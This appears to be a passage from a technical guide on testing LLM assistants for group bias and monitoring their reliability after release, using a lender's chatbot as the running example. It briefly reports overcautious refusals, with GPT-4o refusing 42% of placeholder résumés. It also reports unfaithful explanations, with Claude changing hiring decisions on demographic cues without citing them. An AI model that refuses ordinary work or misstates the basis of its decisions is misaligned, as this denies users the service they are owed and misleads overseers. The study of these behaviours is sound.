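| Portrayal | The text stereotypes or demeans a group | Its examples of people in debt are always single mothers | Replies that a reader marks as stereotyped |

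*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) compared letters generated from 30 pairs of prompts for applicants to surgical training. The prompts in each pair differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns. Letters for men and women were similar in length and in broad measures of style, but differed slightly in some categories of words. These differences in portrayal could also affect allocation if they influenced who got a training place. However, the study compared 28 word categories, and one or two would be expected to differ by chance at the 5% level.

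### A recipe for the lender's assistant

The lender can adapt the name-swap method to free text in five steps:

1. Choose the harm. Here the main concern is that the assistant discourages women from applying.
2. Build matched sets, which are copies of one case that differ only in a signal of group membership. The lender takes 40 real customer questions and writes each in two versions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. It uses many different names so that no single name determines the result.
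3. Collect replicates by submitting the identical input again. Ten replies to each version give 400 replies for men and 400 for women.
4. Turn each reply into a number. Staff or a judge model (a language model that grades the outputs of another system) record whether the reply discourages an application, states the fee correctly or refuses to answer. They don't see the customer's name.
5. Compare the gap with the noise floor, the gap that would appear from run-to-run variation alone if group membership had no effect. For each question, the lender shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" among the 20 replies and recalculates the overall gap. It repeats this several thousand times.

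The results below are invented. The last column assumes that the rates are similar across questions. If some questions almost always get the same advice, the shuffled gaps will be smaller.

| Measure | Men | Women | Gap (women minus men) | Range of 95% of shuffled gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourages an application | 24% | 31% | +7 points | −6.2 to +6.2 |
| States the fee correctly | 94% | 93% | −1 point | −3.4 to +3.4 |
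| Refuses to answer | 2.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 points | −2.1 to +2.1 |

Only the first gap is outside its range. But the lender has tested three measures, and a Bonferroni correction widens the first range to 7.6 points in either direction, so a gap of 7 points could still be due to chance. The sensible next step is to collect new replies and test only that measure. With 30 new replies to each version, the range would be 3.6 points in either direction, small enough to confirm or dismiss a gap of this size.

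Extra replies make the lender more certain only about these 40 questions. If the gap comes from three questions about maternity leave, the overall figure will depend on how many such questions the lender included. To learn how the assistant treats customers in general, the lender needs more questions, drawn from what customers ask.

A version without a name can also reveal effects that a comparison of men with women could miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings of the same résumés with and without names. One model rated an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Another rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either name. If the lender finds a gap between men and women, the nameless version helps show whether the assistant discourages women or encourages men.

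After the assistant's release, the lender can repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. It can also feed each new pair of replies into the betting test from the previous section, scoring each reply 1 if it discourages an application and 0 otherwise.

### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to real conversations. First-person fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone it assesses, such as a job applicant. The OpenAI researchers collected about 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT users and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or a story. Six OpenAI models then answered messages as if the users had different names. The test stopped after one reply because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

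A judge model, GPT-4o, compared two replies to the same message. It decided whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and if so, which reply the stereotype would assign to the woman. The researchers hid who had received which reply, because the judge had otherwise labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. They then calculated

net stereotype rate = share of pairs that match the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

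The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. For example, one user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a chatbot chooses each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and in another 25% the reverse happens, so the net rate is zero. If the chatbot instead chose education for 60% of women and 40% of men, 36% of pairs would match the stereotype and 16% would reverse it, so the net rate would be 20%.

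On a random sample of messages, the net stereotype rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were higher when the models wrote stories, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 but staying below 1% for the others. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies. They also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found stereotype rates roughly 3 to 12 times as high as in the finished versions.

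The results for gender are more trustworthy than those for race. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.86 with average human ratings for gender stereotypes, but only at 0.67 for stereotypes about Black users and 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. The next section covers the errors of judge models. OpenAI was also testing its own products, and outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because the conversations are private. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested.

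A low average across tasks may also be a poor guide to a particular use. The lender's customers ask for financial advice but rarely for stories, so the lender needs a separate rate for financial advice.

Name swaps also miss any disadvantage that comes from how people write or what they ask about. Eloundou and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or less education. To test for this, the lender could rewrite its 40 questions as customers still learning English might write them and compare how often the assistant states the fee correctly for each version.

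### Comparing the meaning of long replies

A judge that looks for stereotypes may overlook other differences, such as a tendency to suggest larger loans to men. FiSCo, a method that Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, developed at Amazon, looks for any consistent difference in meaning:

1. The tester asks one question under several names from each group and collects the same number of replies for both.
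2. A language model splits each reply into separate claims, such as "you should wait six months".
3. For each pair of replies, the model checks whether the other reply supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The similarity of the pair is the number of supported claims in both replies divided by the total number of claims.
5. A statistical test compares the similarity of replies from different groups with the similarity of replies from the same group.

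If one reply contains five claims and the other contains six, and four claims in each are supported by the other, their similarity is 8/11, or 0.73. Ten replies per group give 100 pairs between groups and 90 pairs within groups. If names make no difference, a reply to a woman should resemble a reply to a man as closely as it resembles a reply to another woman. Maximum mean discrepancy, described earlier, compares old and new loan applications in the same way.

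The test is Welch's t-test:

t = (mean between groups − mean within groups) / √(variance between / number of pairs between + variance within / number of pairs within)

Suppose the mean similarity is 0.60 between groups and 0.66 within them, and both have a standard deviation of 0.15. Then t is about −2.8, which is a significant difference under FiSCo.

Checking individual claims helps when replies use similar words to give different advice. In one of the paper's examples, one sentence describes a woman planning a master's degree in computer science, and the other describes a man planning one in engineering management. BERTScore, an older measure of text similarity, scores the pair 0.95 out of 1, while FiSCo scores it 0.27. On 383 comparisons that people labelled, FiSCo matched the label 80% of the time and the best older measure did so 77% of the time.

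The evidence that FiSCo detects bias is weaker. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies for invented people and checked whether the method could tell if two sets of replies were for the same person or different people. FiSCo's accuracy, averaged over the two cases, was 70%, compared with 67% for the next best method. But the invented people differed in more than their group. In one example, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had more than ten years of work experience, so good advice for them should differ.

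FiSCo also raised many false alarms. It reported a difference in about a third of the comparisons where both sets of replies were for the same person, although a test at the 5% level should do so only about 5% of the time. Across nine models, it flagged from 5% of questions (Claude 3 Sonnet, for gender) to 37% (Mistral 7B, for race). Given the false alarms, these figures can't be taken as rates of bias.

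A lender using FiSCo should first compare two batches of replies to the same questions with the same names. If FiSCo flags far more than 5% of these comparisons, the lender could replace the t-test with the shuffling method above, treating each whole reply as one unit. Even then, a significant result would show only that the replies differ, and a person would have to judge whether the difference is harmful.

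### When identical replies are wrong

Name-swap tests treat identical replies as the ideal. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this is sometimes a mistake. US law has applied the military draft to men and not to women, so a chatbot that gives a man and a woman the same answer about whether they could be drafted misinforms one of them. Similarly, an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

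Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded equal treatment of groups in every case. They criticise DiscrimEval for including questions about whether to go on a date, where it counts a preference for one gender or age as bias.

They built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Two scores summarise the results:

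DiffAware = correct distinctions / questions that require a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was justified)

Suppose a model makes the correct distinction in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require one, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the others. Its DiffAware is 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treats groups the same would have a DiffAware of zero but would pass every name-swap test. Wang and colleagues also found that instructions meant to reduce bias can make models worse at recognising relevant differences.

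Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, and their answers depend on facts such as laws or employment statistics. The other four are normative and depend on values. One includes a question about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the "correct" answer, so a low score on this benchmark may reflect disagreement about values. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose and not to average scores across them.

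Models may recognise relevant differences and still fall back on equal treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, using the four normative benchmarks on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. They first asked each model whether the situation justified treating the groups differently, then asked for a decision. This gave a higher DiffAware score than all four other ways of asking in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But DiffAware doesn't penalise unjustified distinctions, so a model could raise its score by distinguishing more often. The researchers also found that correcting a model's answer to the first question didn't always improve its decision.

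For the lender, the objection matters most when customers say something about themselves. Suppose a customer tells the assistant that he is Muslim and asks whether a loan would be compatible with his faith. Many Muslims believe that Islam forbids paying interest, so a good reply would mention this and perhaps suggest an interest-free alternative. The same reply to a Christian customer would be odd. FiSCo would flag the difference between the replies to these two customers, even though it is appropriate.

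If a customer named Fatima asks about the early-repayment fee, her name gives the assistant no reason to bring up religion. Eloundou and colleagues note that a name doesn't reliably indicate someone's group, which is one argument for ignoring it.

The lender therefore needs two sets of test questions. In the first, group membership is irrelevant, and any gap above the noise floor needs an explanation. In the second, the customer states a relevant fact, and staff write down beforehand how the reply should change. Staff then count how often the assistant makes that change and how often it adds a stereotype, such as by assuming the Muslim customer is a recent immigrant.

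## How prompt wording and automated judges distort fairness scores

The measured gap between groups depends partly on how the tester words the question and on who or what grades the answer. If the lender reformats its test questions or replaces its judge model, the gap can change even though the assistant still treats customers the same way.

### Twenty-two versions of each question

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how formatting alone affects fairness scores. The Stanford team tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the difference-awareness questions from the previous section and on a multiple-choice benchmark called BBQ. A BBQ question might ask whether a young or an old person had trouble with a phone. Some questions state the answer. Others give too little information, and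 the right answer to those is that nobody can tell. BBQ scores run from −1 to 1. Positive scores mean a model's answers lean towards stereotypes, negative scores mean they lean against them, and zero is fairest.

The researchers presented the answer choices in 11 ways, for example with letters, numbers or bullets, or not at all. They also asked for the answer either before or after the reasons, which gave 22 versions of each question with the same content. They ran each version five times, then calculated how much of the variance in the scores came from the format for every model and category of question.

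| Score | Median share due to format | Middle half of results | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, answer stated | 55% | 39% to 73% | 106 of 117 |
| BBQ, answer not stated | 61% | 37% to 82% | 95 of 117 |
| DiffAware | 90% | 80% to 96% | 103 of 104 |
| CtxtAware | 85% | 72% to 93% | 101 of 104 |

These shares are easy to misread. With 22 versions and five runs, chance alone would produce a share of about 19%. The total includes only variation between formats and between repeated runs, so a share of 90% doesn't mean format matters more than the choice of model. If repeated runs give nearly identical scores, even a tiny effect of format will account for most of the variance.

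A model's score can vary widely with the format of the questions. On one set of difference-awareness questions, GPT-5.5's DiffAware score ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.34 to 0.58. On another set, the older Gemma 2 9B ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. In the categories for which the paper plots rankings, models routinely moved between the top and the bottom.

Some BBQ scores also changed sign between prompt formats. GLM 4.7 Flash scored +0.122 on physical appearance in one format and −0.002 in another. The paper counts this as a reversal, but −0.002 is practically zero, so the format mainly determined whether the model looked biased. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores furthest from and nearest to zero never had opposite signs, but they still differed in size. GPT-5.5's score for socio-economic status, for example, ranged from −0.05 to −0.16.

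A lender that tracks a benchmark score over time should therefore keep the format fixed. If it has to change the format, it should run the old and new versions side by side at least once, or it may mistake the effect of the new format for fairness drift. Before claiming that one model is fairer than another, it should compare them in several formats and publish the range of results.

### Who gives way in a conversation

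Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should stop grading answers to test questions and instead observe how models behave in conversation. In their method, two copies of the same model discuss a benchmark question. One copy receives an identity, such as "a Black physician", and the other receives none. Each answers alone, then sees both answers from the previous round and answers again. The researchers measure how often an agent gives way:

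shift rate = times an agent adopts the other's previous answer / times their previous answers differed

Suppose a model gives way in 40 of 100 disagreements when it is assigned no identity, but in only 30 when its instructions say it is Black. The identity has lowered its shift rate by 10 percentage points. The questions have nothing to do with the model's identity, so Tang and colleagues treat any such difference as unequal treatment.

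The study used 8 million transcripts from eight models, with questions from BBQ, DiscrimEval and the difference-awareness benchmarks, to look for effects that were significant on all three. In 10 of 48 combinations of model and identity, a model playing a person with that identity gave up its position less often, and in no combination did it do so more often. Most of the 10 involved the identities "Black" and "older", mainly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. Where paired identities differed on all three benchmarks, models playing Black, older or female people held their positions more than those playing white, young or male people.

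The researchers also revealed one agent's identity to the other. This produced a consistent difference between groups only in GLM 4.7 Flash, which yielded more to Black agents than to white ones and more to women than to men.

Agreement across three benchmarks makes chance an unlikely explanation, but most combinations showed no consistent effect. All the conversations used a single format, with the answer choices hidden and the reasons first. Comparing two identities in the same format cancels any effect the format has on both equally, but not an effect that is larger for one identity. The study's results may therefore not hold in the 22 formats that changed the benchmark scores.

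It doesn't show harm to users either. No people took part, and the conversations didn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is also unclear who would be harmed if a model defends its answers more firmly while playing a Black physician. A more relevant test for the lender would measure whether its assistant backs down more readily when customers from one group dispute a fee.

### Instructions against bias in realistic prompts

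Tamkin and colleagues found that adding a sentence against discrimination greatly reduced the gaps in a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). The models decided whether to interview information technology candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race and gender. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about fair hiring.

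In bare prompts, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models (which anyone can download). The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

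Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The diversity language from Meta's careers page didn't cause the gaps, which were about as large after the researchers deleted it. The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision about a résumé when the demographic signals changed, but it never mentioned race or gender as a reason.

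Part of the increase may come from stricter selection. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the bare setting and 40% in the realistic one, and a preference has little effect on interview rates when nearly everyone gets an interview. If the model's preference had stayed the same in log odds, the gap would have grown from 2 points to about 4, so stricter selection alone does not explain the rise to 11.

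Karvonen and Marks then changed the models internally. They compared a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for text about different groups, and found the direction u in which the averages differed. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved each activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

The method usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a lender that rents a model through an online interface can't use it.

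One reader objected in the comments on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, that real job adverts mostly describe duties and requirements, which the prompts barely mentioned. The post's author agreed, explaining that most of the résumés wouldn't have suited any one job. Another reader guessed that models imitate the bias they expect from a named company's screening software. Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that a company's name alone has less effect. Their prompts named real companies, job titles and locations, but gaps in favour of Black candidates never exceeded about 3 points, even without an instruction against bias.

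Later studies also cast doubt on whether instructions can correct bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score Japanese résumés from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher than equally qualified men, and telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference. Replacing the name with a placeholder eliminated almost the whole gap, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of requests because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

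The direction of the bias varies more than Karvonen and Marks's results suggest. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised Singapore résumés in which languages and hobbies still hinted at ethnicity and gender. Résumés associated with Chinese and white men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking the models for reasons didn't reliably reduce the gaps, and it increased them in some models.

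The direction of the measured bias can also depend on what the tester asks for. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women but recommended paying them less. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. The male versions received estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average, though they also used words like "decisive" where the female versions used words like "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

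Training models to follow instructions may explain some of the preference for women and Black candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared models before and after this training and found that both preferences were about five times as strong afterward. But the effect of education was about six times as strong, so the models may simply respond more to everything in a résumé after this training.

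Newer models have replaced those that Karvonen and Marks tested, and the September 2026 study in the previous section found no significant gaps in five current models, so the lender can't assume its own system has a gap of 11 points. It should test the full prompt it uses, including any company description or approval target, rather than relying on a test of a bare prompt.

### How judge models grade replies

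The lender's staff can read only a small share of the assistant's replies, so a judge model grades the rest. It receives the customer's question, the reply, a rubric that defines harm and any reference material, such as the price list. It then labels the reply harmful or harmless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also describes judges that compare two replies and choose the better one.

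In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described biases in judge models, which favoured replies in a particular position, longer replies and replies they had generated themselves. To reduce the position bias, testers can show the judge each pair of replies in both orders and count only consistent verdicts. A preference for longer replies can create a gap in scores between groups if the assistant writes more to men than to women. Changing the format of a judge's instructions may also change its grades, because the judge is itself a language model responding to a prompt.

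To check a judge, staff grade a sample of the same replies without seeing its labels. The simplest measure is the share of replies on which they agree, but this can mislead when harm is rare. If 5% of replies are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with staff 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

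The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1. To monitor fairness, the lender also needs to know, for each group, what share of harmful replies the judge catches and what share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. One overall figure isn't enough. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT, the judge matched human ratings much better for gender stereotypes than for racial ones.

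### A gap that the judge creates

Suppose 5% of the assistant's replies to each group, A and B, are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies. It also wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies to group A and 10% of those to group B. This could happen if group B includes many Muslim customers and the judge misclassifies appropriate advice about interest-free loans as stereotyping.

| Out of 2,000 replies per group | Group A | Group B |
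|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 95 | 190 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 1,805 | 1,710 |
| Measured harm | 9.25% | 14% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The judge reports a gap of 4.75 percentage points where none exists. With 2,000 replies per group, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the gap would be statistically significant in an ordinary test. More replies would only make the false result look more certain. The shuffling test from the previous section wouldn't help, because it accounts only for random variation, and the judge's errors differ systematically between groups.

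The same judge could also hide a real gap. If 10.6% of replies to group A and 5% of replies to group B were harmful, it would flag 14% of replies to each group as harmful.

### Correcting for known error rates

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the measured rate combines correct and false flags:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

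Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For group A this is (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%, and for group B it is (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%, so the false gap disappears.

The lender must use separate error rates for each group. If it applied the average false-flag rate of 7.5% to both, it would estimate 2.1% for group A and 7.9% for group B. The false gap would grow from 4.75 points to almost 6.

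Fiedler found the same problem when comparing models. To save human work, testers may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them to correct another model's scores. On biology questions, the judges distinguished right from wrong answers much less well for one model than for the other. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models favoured the less accurate one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model's answers before sharing a correction, and the same logic applies to sharing one across groups of customers.

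The judge's error rates are also uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. The denominator of the correction is smaller for a weak judge, so any error in the numerator has a larger effect. If a judge flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

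### Combining human and machine grades

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human grades and uses the judge to make them more precise. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the method requires a small sample with both human and machine grades and a larger one with machine grades only:

estimate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample)

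With λ = 1, this is the same calculation as in Zhang and colleagues' drift monitor, described earlier. The judge's over-flagging affects both of its rates equally, so it cancels out.

The weight λ determines how much the judge's grades count. Any fixed value gives an unbiased estimate, but a poor choice makes it less precise. The table shows what the lender could expect in the example above, where the true gap is zero and each group has 200 human grades and 2,000 additional machine grades.

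| Method | Average estimated gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 4.75 points | ±2.0 points |
| Correction with error rates from the 200 human grades | About 0 | ±6.8 points |
| Human grades alone | 0 | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0 | ±5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ for each group | 0 | ±3.6 points |

Here, adding the judge's grades improves on the human grades alone only with the right weights, about 0.44 for group A and 0.29 for group B. Software can estimate these weights from the data. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a version that chooses a separate weight for each part of a population. Even with the best weights, cutting the margin to 1.8 points would take four times as many judge and human grades, including 800 human grades for each group.

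Relying on very few human grades is risky. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites research in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than ordinary methods when human grades were very scarce. Its software, evalstats, requires at least 15 human grades. The lender needs far more for rare harms, because if 5% of replies are harmful, a sample of 15 would contain less than one harmful reply on average.

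In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) reduced the need for human labels by combining several classifiers. They estimated the classifiers' performance from 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, with errors about a fifth of those from the labelled cases alone. A lender might try this with several automated judges, but the estimates could be misleading if the judges make the same mistakes.

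The human-graded sample must also resemble the replies the lender wants to assess. If staff grade only replies that led to complaints, prediction-powered inference can give biased results. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works in such cases if the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is harmful. The lender could then reuse last month's error rates, but those rates would be too low if a new version of the assistant wrote in a style that the judge misreads more often.

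All these corrections treat the human grades as correct. If staff also mistake advice about interest-free loans for stereotyping, the corrected gap will contain their error. The lender can have two people grade each reply independently and ask someone who knows Islamic finance to settle their disagreements, but this won't catch mistakes that both graders make.

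## Monitoring the reliability of language models after release

The lender rents the language model behind its chat assistant from a supplier, which can change the model or its servers without notice. The lender's staff also edit the assistant's instructions, and customers start asking about new topics. A monitor has to show whether the answers are still as good as they were at release and, if not, where to look for the cause.

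### What reliability means for text

The most direct measure is the rate of wrong or unsupported claims. A grader splits each reply into separate claims and checks them against the lender's price list and loan terms. A claim is wrong if these documents contradict it, and unsupported if they neither confirm nor contradict it. Unsupported claims may still be true, but the lender can't vouch for them. Rates per claim and per reply can be very different. If each reply contains ten claims, 2% of claims are wrong and errors occur independently, about 18% of replies contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^10).

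Agreement between repeated answers shows how much a customer's answer depends on chance. Suppose testers ask about the early-repayment fee ten times and get the right figure eight times and the same wrong figure twice. Of the 45 possible pairs of replies, 29 agree, or 64%. Testers should compare only the figures, because two replies can state the same fee in different words. High agreement doesn't mean the answers are right, since an assistant that always quotes last year's fee would have 100% agreement.

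When a language model receives the same request several times, its answers may seldom agree. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) cites research on code generation in which 60% to 70% of tasks had no identical test outputs across repeated requests. Operators can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its next word, but a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

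Stability means that the error rate and the level of agreement stay about the same from week to week. The lender needs records from several ordinary weeks to judge it, because both measures fluctuate even when nothing has changed.

### The parts of a monitor

The lender can write a fixed set of test questions with known answers and rerun it on a schedule. Suppose it asks 200 questions five times each, every week, and 5% of the replies are wrong. Chance alone could move the error rate by up to about 1.9 percentage points from one week to the next (the 95% margin), so a rise from 5% to 6% would usually go unnoticed. Staff also have to update the known answers when a fee changes, or correct replies will count as errors.

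Frequent testing can be expensive for outsiders. DailyBench ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). A lender could easily afford that, but testing hundreds of models this way would cost more than a volunteer could pay.

A fixed set covers only the questions somebody thought of, so the lender also needs a random sample of real conversations. If staff grade 300 conversations and find six with a serious error, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. A judge model can grade many more, if staff check its errors as the previous section describes. Comparing results from the sample and the fixed set helps to locate a fault. If the error rate rises in real conversations but holds steady on the fixed set, customers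 may be asking harder questions, or the model may be failing on something the fixed set doesn't cover.

User signals, such as thumbs-up clicks and complaints, arrive fastest and cost almost nothing to collect, but the people who send them are not a random sample. Suppose 95% of 10,000 customers are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied customers and 5% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The lender receives 95 positive ratings and 25 negative ones, so 21% of ratings are negative although only 5% of customers are dissatisfied. If a new button design raises the share of satisfied customers who leave a rating to 2%, the negative share falls to 12% even though the answers have not changed.

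Ratings also measure whether customers liked a reply, not whether it was correct. A customer who is politely quoted the wrong fee has no reason to complain until the bill arrives.

Privacy limits what the lender can read, because customers may mention a divorce, an illness or a debt to a relative. Staff can strip out names and account numbers before grading, but this removes some of the information they need to compare groups. The lender could instead rely on conversations that customers choose to report, but that sample would be biased.

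### Changes behind an interface

The lender sends each question to the supplier's application programming interface (API) and receives a reply, without seeing the model. Suppliers often sell access to a named, fixed version, but the model behind the name may still change. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a supplier may install new software or chips, retrain the model to resist misuse, or substitute a compressed version to save money. Somebody may also tamper with the model. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its maker, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

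Switching to a better model can still cause problems, because developers tune their instructions to a particular model's quirks. Public notices may not help much. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted a notice headed *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* that listed three affected services. It gave no cause at first, and customers couldn't tell from it whether answers had become worse or only slower.

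Customers can try to detect changes themselves. Dima and colleagues had each of five older OpenAI models write 2,000 invented reviews, along with news stories and tweets, and compared features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, described earlier for credit scores, could tell the models apart by these features. But generating so much text every day is slow, and the differences between separate models are larger than those an unannounced update might cause.

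### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. Before choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every token it could use. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these, usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens. The method has five steps:

1. Send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and ask for a single token in reply.
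2. Record the log probabilities that come with it. A token with a 50% chance has a log probability of about −0.69.
3. Repeat this to collect equal numbers of samples from two periods, such as ten from last week and ten from this week. If a token is missing from one sample's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period. The distance between the periods is the average absolute difference, where n is the number of tokens, and a_i and b_i are the two averages for token i:

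   S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

5. Shuffle all the samples into two random groups many times and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.70, −1.20 and −3.00 last week and have averages of −0.74, −1.16 and −3.10 this week. Then S is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.10)/3 = 0.06. The shuffling step is needed because these values fluctuate even when the model stays the same. A server processes several customers' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different chips.

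To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They trained some on between 1 and 512 extra examples, added random noise to others, and set a share of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero in the rest. They compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. Detection quality is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

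| Method | What it compares | Detection quality (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.96) | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.88 (0.80 to 0.94) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 (0.61 to 0.73) | $146 |

The costs are based on sending each prompt once an hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so collecting ten samples takes ten hours. The first two intervals overlap, and the advantage in cost is much clearer than in overall detection. Log-probability tracking was, however, notably better at detecting subtle changes. It reached a score of 0.9 when the researchers set about one weight in 1,000 to zero. The algebra test reached that score only at one in 16, and model equality testing only at half. All three methods had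 difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of retraining that changes a model far less than ordinary training.

The team then sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) from ten providers. Over more than four months they collected 1.7 million responses and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two changes were counted twice because they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were at most 35 separate changes. All but three of the 37 involved open-weight models, whose users might expect a more stable product. The team flagged no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

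These counts are probably too low. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so the hourly monitoring excluded the subtle changes that the method could detect in the benchmark. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Two providers declined to share details, and two others didn't reply.

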